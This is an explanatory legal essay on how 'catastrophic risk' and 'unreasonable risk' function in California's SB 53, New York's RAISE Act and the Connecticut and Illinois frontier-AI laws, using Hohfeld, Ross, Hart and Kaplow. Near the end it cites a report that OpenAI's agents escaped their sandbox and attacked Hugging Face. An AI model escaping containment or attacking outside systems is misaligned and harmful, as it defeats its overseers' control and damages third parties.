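# Giving "unreasonable risk" and "catastrophic risk" a legal meaning in AI statutes

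## The two parts of a term's legal meaning

Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed statutes on the most capable artificial intelligence models, chiefly because such a model might help someone cause a disaster or cause one itself by acting outside human control. Most of the duties in these statutes depend on a short phrase about risk. California's phrase is "catastrophic risk". New York's, in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, was "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Both are evaluative terms, because applying them requires judging how bad or how justified something is. To obey such a statute, a company has to know both how to tell whether the phrase applies and what legal consequences follow if it does, and it can know one without knowing the other.

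### The laws and whom they bind

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened an expert working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two.

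New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. Governor Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She signed amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with something close to California's law.

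The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 1, 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models, where the key term is "systemic risk", have applied since August 2, 2025. The other two state measures in this group are Illinois's SB 315 and Connecticut's SB 5.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies have the heavier duties. New York adopted the same definitions in its amendments. Its first text had instead set a spending threshold of more than $100 million on computing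 across all of a developer's frontier models.

### What follows from a term, and when it applies

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, but it did not define "unreasonable".

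Suppose a company's tests suggest that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic by one in 100,000, and that the model would also speed up vaccine research. The statute clearly bars the release if this risk is unreasonable, but it contains no definition or test that the company's lawyers could use to decide whether it is.

California's lawmakers left a smaller gap of the same kind. Every large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and must not make materially false statements about such risk, whether or not any of its models poses one. If a catastrophic risk materializes and harm results, the developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The long definition of catastrophic risk specifies in numbers how large the harm must be, but it covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the legislature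 defined neither adjective. The lawyers with the one-in-100,000 estimate therefore still do not know whether a chance that small is material.

The jural meaning of a term consists of the duties, powers, prohibitions or penalties that follow when it applies, whom they affect, and who decides. Its normative content is the standard for judging whether the term applies. Both are working definitions.

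In common-law countries, for example, a driver owes other people on the road reasonable care. If she fails to take it and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue her, and a judge or jury decides whether she fell short and how much she pays. These rules are the jural meaning of "reasonable care", and a law student can learn them without knowing whether 30 miles an hour was too fast. To judge the speed, the student needs the standard, which is roughly what a careful and competent driver would have done on that road, in that weather, with children nearby. A posted limit of 40 does not settle the question, because 30 in thick fog may be careless. The judge or jury has to consider how likely an accident was, how bad it would have been and how much trouble it would have been to slow down.

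Either part can change without the other. If a legislature made the same lapse a crime, the jural meaning of "reasonable care" would change, even though careful driving would look the same. Conversely, reading messages at the wheel became careless once drivers had mobile phones, without anyone rewriting the duty.

### Hohfeld's jural relations

The adjective "jural" comes from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who published two articles on the basic concepts of law in 1913 and 1917. He complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and he separated them by asking what each one implies for another person. If the cyclist has a right that the driver take care, the driver has a duty to the cyclist to take care. If one person has a power, meaning an ability to change another's legal position by some act, the other has a liability. Hohfeld used "liability"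 to mean exposure to that change, whether or not any money is owed. He added two more pairs, privilege with no-right and immunity with disability, and called the whole set jural relations.

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the first version of the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counts as an unreasonable risk. In Hohfeld's terms, the attorney general had a power to bring a civil action, and developers had the matching liability to face one. If a case had gone to judgment, a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, so the objection is too strong as a statement of the law. It has some force in practice, because the Act gave private citizens no right to sue under it. The attorney general would have chosen which risks a court considered, and a company facing a $10 million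 penalty might well settle before a court ruled.

Hohfeld's scheme can describe every legal relation between the attorney general, the court and the developer, but it cannot determine whether the model in the example is safe enough to release.

### Ross's tû-tû and Brożek's reply

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross went further in separating a legal word from any content of its own. *On tû-tû*, by Brożek, reconstructs Ross's 1951 argument before attacking it. Ross imagined a tribe in the South Pacific whose members become "tû-tû" by eating the chief's food, killing a totem animal or meeting their mother-in-law. Anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross then asked what the word stands for.

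"Tû-tû" might stand for the triggers, meaning that someone has done one of the three forbidden things. But then the rule "whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû" means only that whoever eats the chief's food has done one of the three things, which is true but uninformative. The word might instead stand for the consequence, being due for purification, but then the rule that tû-tû people must undergo purification becomes empty in the same way. Nor can it stand for the consequence in one rule and the triggers in the other, because an argument that uses a word in two senses is invalid, and the tribe could no longer conclude that a man who ate the food needs purifying. Ross inferred that the word refers to nothing.

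Ross argued that people keep the word because it saves rules. Suppose that tû-tû people are also unfit for combat and for hunting. With three triggers and three consequences, the tribe needs six rules if it has the word and nine if it does not. With ten of each, it needs twenty rules with the word and a hundred without it. Ross thought "ownership" worked the same way, linking the many ways of acquiring a thing (buying it, inheriting it, winning a bet) to the many things an owner may do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a group of Scandinavian legal realists who likewise held that words such as "right" denote nothing.

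"Catastrophic risk" serves as this kind of link in SB 53. The drafters defined it once and then used it in the rules on frameworks, reports to the state and false statements. Replacing the phrase with its definition everywhere would only make the statute longer, though the definition itself contains "foreseeable and material". "Unreasonable" in New York's first text can't be replaced in this way, because the legislature listed no triggers for it. Nor can anyone find out whether a risk is unreasonable by asking a witness, as the tribe can ask the cook whether a man ate the chief's food.

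Brożek, a Polish legal philosopher, objects that Ross's argument would also show that "totem animal" and "food" refer to nothing. Suppose that lions, tigers and albino animals all count as totem animals, and that people must worship totem animals by sacrifice. "Totem animal" then links triggers to a consequence just as "tû-tû" does, so by Ross's reasoning it too refers to nothing. The same follows for "food" if mangoes count as food and there is a rule that people must share food. Since Ross certainly believed that food exists, Brożek concludes that Ross had decided beforehand which words name real things, rather than deriving this from his argument. Brożek does accept the weaker claim that someone with a purely naturalistic view of law can consistently treat "ownership" or "right" as naming nothing.

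Brożek also thinks such words do more than save space. They tie rules together, so that a lawyer can combine them as premises and draw conclusions, which a list of separate rules doesn't allow. They also help with new cases. He imagines that someone kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. The word "tû-tû" gives the elders some guidance, and they would probably order purification, whereas without the word they would have to invent a rule.

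The criticism of Ross's logic seems right, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between jural meaning and normative content, since one can describe a word's linking role without claiming that the word refers to nothing. The example of the elders, if anything, supports the distinction. Their reasoning works only if they see something that the listed triggers have in common, perhaps respect for what belongs to the chief. That is a vague standard that goes beyond the link, so even "tû-tû", on Brożek's telling, has a little normative content.

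### Evaluative, vague and technical words

Evaluative terms are easily mistaken for merely vague ones, partly because many are both. "Tall" is vague but not evaluative. Some men are borderline cases even when their exact height is known, but people who disagree about whether they are tall are not disagreeing about value. A rule that "tall" means over 180 centimetres would settle the question with little loss. With "unreasonable", people may agree on every fact, including the odds, the possible deaths and the price of a precaution, and still disagree because they weigh those facts differently. A lawmaker who defines "unreasonable" by a number takes a side in that disagreement.

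A technical term such as "10^26 operations" has neither feature. An engineer can count operations, and a dispute over the count is a dispute of fact. California's lawmakers plainly wanted the definition of a frontier model to work this way. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the aim of simple tests that outsiders can verify. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk." Even the technical definition requires some judgment, because the count includes computing for "other material modifications" to a model, and somebody has to decide which modifications are material.

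Descriptive words can also require evaluation when they appear in a statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law and language illustrates this with the English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951). It was an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that they should have found the coop to be a vehicle. Everyone in the case knew what "vehicle" means in English, but to apply the word they had to weigh the purpose of protecting road surfaces against the principle that nobody should face a criminal penalty unless the law clearly imposes one. The answer might have been different if the statute had taxed vehicles.

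The case also counts against treating jural meaning and normative content as entirely separate, since the penalty attached to the word was one reason for reading it narrowly. But "vehicle" and "unreasonable" still differ. A court needs value judgements to decide whether a chicken coop towed down the road is a "vehicle", but not to decide whether an ordinary lorry is one. It needs them every time it applies "unreasonable", even when the answer is obvious.

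Philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong or permissible, evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Thick concepts, such as cruel, selfish or courageous, both evaluate and describe. An act can be bad in many ways, for example, but it is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others. The labels come from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), though R.M. Hare had drawn a similar line in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. "Unreasonable" is close to the thin end. "Catastrophic" is thicker, because a catastrophe has to be large. Enoch and Toh (2013), in *Legal as a Thick Concept*, propose that "legally valid" is also thick.

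A drafter working with a thick concept needs to know whether its description can be separated from its evaluation and written into law alone. John McDowell argued that in general it cannot, because someone who does not grasp the point of calling things courageous could not predict which new cases competent speakers would call courageous. No neutral description would therefore pick out exactly the right cases. If he is right, no list of deaths and dollar amounts will exactly match the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic". A legislature can still use such a list, because it may stipulate what a word means in its own statute. SB 53 requires harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a fire that killed 49 people could fall below the threshold even though everyone in the town would consider it a catastrophe.

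## Working out what the term does in the statute

To learn how much hangs on a phrase like "catastrophic risk", a lawyer has to find every sentence of the statute that contains it, because its jural meaning can change from one sentence to the next. The same questions apply at each place:

1. What is the phrase's role here? It may trigger a duty, state what a duty requires, forbid an act, mark what someone must disclose, or protect a person who speaks up.
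2. Who judges first whether it applies, and at what moment?
3. Who can review that judgement, and on what proof?
4. What does a wrong answer cost, and whom?

Another way to work out what the phrase does is to check whether a different ruling on it would change anyone's obligations. Take the company whose tests suggest that a release would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by one in 100,000. If the company has the same obligations whether or not a judge rules that this risk is "material", the phrase only names a subject, as "fire" does in a law that requires every hotel to publish a fire plan. If its obligations depend on the ruling, the phrase is a condition, as "fire" is in a law that requires hotels to report fires, and the company can't know its duty until it knows what the phrase covers.

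### SB 53, provision by provision

Under California's SB 53, a developer's size determines whether it must publish a safety framework, so "catastrophic risk" determines only what the framework must contain. The developer must describe how it approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer chooses the thresholds itself. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

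The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has written, or face a penalty. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some capability level without a particular safeguard, releasing one anyway violates SB 53. This is the closest the statute comes to limiting dangerous conduct, but the company writes the limit and may rewrite it. The attorney general would have to prove that the company broke its own commitment, but not that the model was dangerous. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

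Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest in the class. SB 53 sets no special standard of proof for these cases, so the ordinary civil standard (more likely than not) would presumably apply.

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company with the one-in-100,000 estimate would have to summarise its assessment whether it judged the risk material or negligible. SB 53 sets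 no maximum acceptable risk, so a developer that accurately reports an alarming result has still met its reporting duty.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 does not give the office power to reject an assessment or stop a developer from using a model.

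The meaning of "catastrophic risk" starts to affect the outcome under the ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Suppose the company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk while its files contain the one-in-100,000 estimate. Whether the announcement is false depends on whether a chance that small is "material". The company can avoid the problem by publishing the estimate.

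A speaker has a defence if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly denies a danger has no defence. A court would have to judge what the company could reasonably have said given what it knew, a narrower question than whether the risk was worth taking. The text does not specify which side must prove good faith.

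SB 53 bans every frontier developer from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only large ones, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that lies. The same gap exists for the 15-day incident reports that every frontier developer must file after a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

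Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident are defined in terms of catastrophic risk, so for those two the phrase helps determine whether a developer must report. The developer makes that judgment first, when it discovers the event, and the Office of Emergency Services reviews the report. Members of the public can also submit reports, so the state may hear about an event that a company has classified as minor.

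The last group of provisions protects employees, and here the employee is the first to judge whether a catastrophic risk exists. A frontier developer may not prevent a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, from reporting certain information, or punish her for doing so. She may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over her or over the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has violated the rest of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, where a good-faith belief is enough.

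If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her protected activity probably contributed to the firing, but not that a catastrophic risk existed. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can award her attorney's fees.

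California's protections for employees who report dangers are in its Labor Code, where the legislature defined "catastrophic risk" a second time. This definition refers to any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), not only to frontier models as the first does. An employee who reports a danger from one of her company's smaller models can therefore be protected, even though no framework or transparency report has to cover that model.

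The phrase "catastrophic risk" also limits what local governments may do. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In Hohfeld's terms, cities and counties have a disability, meaning they lack the legal power to make such rules. A broad reading of the phrase would displace more local rules, which would work against safety advocates who want a broad reading elsewhere in the Act.

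None of these provisions prohibits a company from taking a catastrophic risk. The penalty section covers only missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. In the findings at the start of SB 53, lawmakers wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they did not make this a duty. A company that foresees a catastrophic risk from a model can release it without violating SB 53 if it assesses and discloses the risk and follows its own framework. It may still be liable under other law, such as negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

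### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut's SB 5 became Public Act 26-15 on May 27, 2026, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). Its rules for frontier developers took effect on October 1. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* (2026) describes them as whistleblower protections that largely copy California's but don't require a framework or public report. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is nearly the same as California's but leaves loss of control off the list of events. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel by January 1, 2027, and pass its reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation and a court order that stays in force during an appeal.

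The phrase nevertheless matters more to a Connecticut employee than to a Californian one. In California she can rely on a broken rule, such as a framework the company ignored, without having a view about danger. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises the Connecticut act as requiring a risk employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, unless she already counts as a whistleblower under the state's general law. If a court later decided that a one-in-100,000 chance could not reasonably seem "substantial", she might lose her protection.

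Summaries of the Connecticut act differ on what it requires of developers. According to one on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, developers must also "take immediate action to eliminate dangers". Davis Polk mentions only a duty to update the employee on the investigation and on any action taken in response. If the statute does require action, "catastrophic risk" in Connecticut triggers a duty to make something safer, which is more than it does anywhere in SB 53. A compliance lawyer would have to check the wording of the act itself.

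In Illinois, the engrossed text of SB 315, which predates the signed act, repeats California's definition and most of its duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material departures. The audit does not turn the phrase into a limit on risk, because the auditor can find full compliance when a company follows a framework that tolerates a certain danger. Illinois also gives developers less time than California does to report incidents, 72 hours from when they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

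The bill does ban developing, deploying or operating frontier models, but the ban enforces a filing requirement and does not depend on catastrophic risk. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may do any of these things in Illinois without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people, and failing to file it costs $1,000 a day.

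### The roles compared

New York's repealed ban on deployment is the last row, for contrast.

| Law | Place | Consequence | First judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework | Publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it | Developer, which sets its own thresholds | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Summarise risk assessments at release | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
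| California SB 53 | Summaries for the state | Report assessments of internal use | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | False statements | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk | Developer, when it speaks | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports | Report within 15 days | Developer, on discovery | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
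| California SB 53 | Whistleblower rules | Do not silence or punish the employee | Employee | Court order and attorney's fees |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Whistleblower rules and internal channel | Do not punish the employee; pass reports to directors | Employee | Up to $1,000 per violation, court order |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed) | Yearly audit | Have an outsider check compliance | Developer, then auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for skipping the audit |
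| New York RAISE Act, first text | Deployment | Do not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | Developer | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |

Leaving a term's normative content unsettled matters more when the term has heavier consequences. The size of the fine is only part of this, because it also matters whether the penalty depends on the term. SB 53 sets the same $1 million ceiling for a missing framework as for a false statement, but anyone can see that a framework is missing without deciding what "material" means. Under New York's first text, the undefined word "unreasonable" decided whether the company with the one-in-100,000 estimate could release its model at all. Leaving "material" undefined matters much less in California, because most of SB 53 applies in the same way whatever the word means, though this also makes the law unlikely to stop a dangerous model.

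### Mistaking a disclosure trigger for a safety standard

People who skip this step tend to read a disclosure rule as a safety standard, and so take "this model poses a catastrophic risk" to mean "this model is illegal". The mistake could matter in a case that four nonprofit groups filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a roughly 25 percent chance the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

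According to 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian report relaying Politico, groups suing five AI companies want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more powerful than their most advanced existing systems. The groups also argue that the companies' conduct violates SB 53.

Concealing a reportable incident or misdescribing a risk would breach SB 53, but the statute has no provision against building dangerous models, if that is what they mean. The executives' warnings are also poor evidence that building them is a violation, because publicly estimating the odds of catastrophe is the kind of candor that SB 53's disclosure rules encourage. A company would come closer to a violation by denying the danger.

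The rest of the suit can stand without SB 53, because the groups also argue that continued development endangers public health and safety, and SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under existing law. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, but SB 53 does not mention private suits for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, so the groups can at least argue that they may seek one. A court would still have to decide whether organisations that have suffered no direct harm can sue.

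The same misreading can cause problems inside a company. A lawyer who believes that a finding of catastrophic risk makes a release unlawful has a reason to discourage staff from writing such findings down. The company's published summaries would then be more optimistic than its internal views, which could violate the ban on misleading statements. Outsiders can instead be too reassured by the statute, assuming that a company in full compliance has shown its models to be safe, or that every alarming event is reported to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

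### Federal preemption as of December 2026

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of December 2, 2026, Congress had passed no statute displacing the state provisions, and no court is known to have blocked them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

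The federal executive has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The commission argues that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, the courts had not yet ruled on the task force's or the commission's position. An executive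 order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but it does not repeal a state statute, so a developer should treat SB 53 as binding.

The closest court case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law, and a district court refused to suspend it. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) put the case before the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in July, with free speech among the issues. A win for xAI could help someone challenge SB 53's publication duties. It would help less against the whistleblower rules, which mostly forbid retaliation and do not require a company to publish anything about its models.

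The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the Illinois audit, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would affect laws already in force. Whistleblower protection is not one of those areas, so Connecticut's rules and California's Labor Code provisions would probably survive even this version.

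On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make the clause a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January. On November 22 the National Governors Association proposed that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Catastrophic risk seems to fall within Washington's role under that proposal, so state officials may defend their authority over it less firmly than their authority over other areas.

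SB 53 also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting requirements, but no others, by following federal rules that don't preempt state law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then choose to comply with that instead.

If Congress sets a minimum standard, someone will have to decide whether a state law is "more protective", which is itself an evaluative term. Illinois would require a yearly audit that California does not, while Connecticut protects employees who report a danger but does not require a public report of it. To rank the Illinois or Connecticut law against a federal statute, a court would first have to work out what each provision requires, of whom, and with what penalty.

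## Deciding how much of the evaluation the text should settle

Once a drafter knows what a word like "unreasonable" will trigger, she has to decide how much of the test for applying it the statute should spell out. She could replace the word with a number, for example by prohibiting any release that raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than one in a million. She could also leave "unreasonable" undefined, as New York's legislature did at first, and let a court decide its meaning when a case comes up. Between these extremes, she could list the considerations that count or have an agency write detailed rules. Legal philosophers and economists have argued about this choice for decades, mostly with examples about parks, roads and factories.

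### Open texture and Hart's two techniques

In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why general rules don't settle every case. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses are plainly vehicles, but roller skates and aeroplanes are doubtful. In the doubtful cases there are reasons for and against using the word and no agreed usage, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture.

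The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it in 1945 for the possibility that a word with a clear use today will become vague when something unforeseen turns up. His examples, as Zeifert describes in *Rethinking Hart*, included a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. Technical terms in a statute have open texture too. If a company trained a model on analogue chips, which do not carry out separate operations, engineers could disagree about whether the training had used more than 10^26 operations.

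Hart argued that drafters should not aim for a rule so detailed that nobody ever has to choose how it applies, "because we are men, not gods". People cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they do not know exactly what they want. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but it has not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun in a toy electric car, because nobody thought of toy cars. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to settle that question about the council's aim, and the dictionary meaning of "vehicle" does not answer it. Likewise, a legislature that bans models for raising epidemic risk may have weighed safety against profit without considering a model that also speeds up vaccine research.

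Officials can avoid the later choice by picking a few features, such as wheels and a motor, and applying the rule to everything that has them, whatever the consequences. Hart objected that this settles future cases "in the dark". But he also thought that people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and that every legal system compromises between this need and the need to leave some questions open until a case arises.

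Hart described two techniques for areas where cases vary too much for a uniform rule. In the first, the legislature sets a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and an agency specifies what meets it in each industry, preferably before anyone faces a penalty. Extreme cases are clear from the start. A rate fails the standard if it is so high that it exploits the public's need for a vital service, or so low that nobody would run the service. Between the extremes, the agency has to find a reasonable compromise among conflicting interests, and Hart denied that there is one correct answer.

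In the second technique, individuals weigh the considerations themselves and a court corrects them afterwards. The famous example is due care in negligence law. A driver should normally stop, look and listen at a crossing, but perhaps not if his passenger is bleeding to death. The drawback is that people may not learn what the standard required until a court rules that they broke it.

Hart recommended the second technique where circumstances vary but their features are familiar from common experience, so that the law can rely on ordinary judgements of what is reasonable. That condition seems to fail for frontier AI, because very few jurors have had to assess whether a chatbot's answers would help someone culture a pathogen. His reasoning therefore supports leaving the judgement to an agency rather than a jury in this field, provided that the agency employs people who can make such an assessment.

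He also explained when a plain rule works. Lawmakers can ban killing outright, instead of requiring "due respect for human life", because hardly anything outweighs a death, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. This suggests that a rule would work well for the size of a catastrophic harm, since almost everybody agrees that an event with hundreds of deaths is terrible, whatever else is true of it. A rule would work poorly for the likelihood of the harm, because people accept small chances of terrible events, for instance by building dams, and whether a chance is worth taking depends on what they get in return.

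### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Kaplow (1992), *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to study the problem in advance, but standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey one and every judge who enforces it has to work out what it requires. So the more often a question will arise, the stronger the case for a rule.

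Let *R* and *S* be the costs of creating the rule and the standard, and let *r* and *s* be the costs of applying each of them once. If people will apply the law *n* times, the rule is cheaper overall when

If *s* is larger than *r*, then *R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns* means that *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that working out a numerical limit on epidemic risk costs $20 million, while the hearings and drafting for the word "unreasonable" cost $2 million. Checking one model costs $1 million under the limit. It costs $4 million under "unreasonable", because the company has to pay lawyers as well as testers. The total costs are equal at six checks, and the limit is cheaper from the seventh on.

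The law is applied each time a company asks its lawyers whether it may release a model, so these checks should be counted as well as lawsuits, which may be very few. If ten developers each release two models a year, there will be more than seven such checks within months. On these figures, the limit would still be the better choice even if lawmakers had to repeat the whole study every year to keep it up to date. Kaplow adds that when people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided later.

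The calculation assumes that paying for a study will produce a sensible limit. If scientists cannot yet estimate how much a model adds to the chance of an epidemic, a $20 million study will produce a number without a good reason for it. Hart's worry about deciding before enough is known then outweighs the saving, however often the question arises.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when it gets its content. A legislature can write a detailed rule in advance, for example one with an exemption for models that only accredited vaccine laboratories may use. A court can also give an open word a crude meaning, for example by holding that any model that fails one industry test poses an unreasonable risk. A drafter who fears a crude rule can therefore write a more detailed one instead of an open standard.

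### The regress of definitions

Defining the evaluative word can still leave part of the evaluation open, though some drafters hope it will let them avoid the choice. California's definition of "catastrophic risk," for example, settles the size of the harm but not the meaning of "material."

If an amendment defined a material risk as one that a careful developer would consider before a release, lawyers would argue about who counts as careful. If the next amendment defined a careful developer as one who takes reasonable precautions, the drafters would be back to "reasonable", close to where New York started. As Hart explained, the rules courts use to interpret statutes also consist of general words that need interpretation.

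The definition was still worth writing because it narrowed the argument to whether the chance of a catastrophe is large enough to count. To settle that too, a drafter has to either write a test that people can apply without weighing anything or name someone whose judgment is final.

A numerical threshold would settle the evaluation most clearly. If the legislature defined a material risk as a yearly chance above one in a million, the company would know when it had one. But the rule will be over-inclusive, catching cases that its purpose gives no reason to catch, and under-inclusive, missing cases that it ought to catch. If the limit governed releases, it would block a model whose vaccine research could be expected to save far more lives than would be lost to the added epidemic risk. It would permit a model with a chance of one in two million even if the company could have removed the danger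 in an afternoon and did not. The result would also depend heavily on the risk estimate, and two competent teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

A numerical threshold still rests on a value judgement. New York's first text and California's law set different casualty figures, and no measurement could show which state was right. Legislators made that judgement once, in public, so that judges would not have to make it in each case. Most people would probably prefer elected legislators to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, so it makes sense for the statute to set the number. But someone still has to judge whether an injury is "serious" before counting it.

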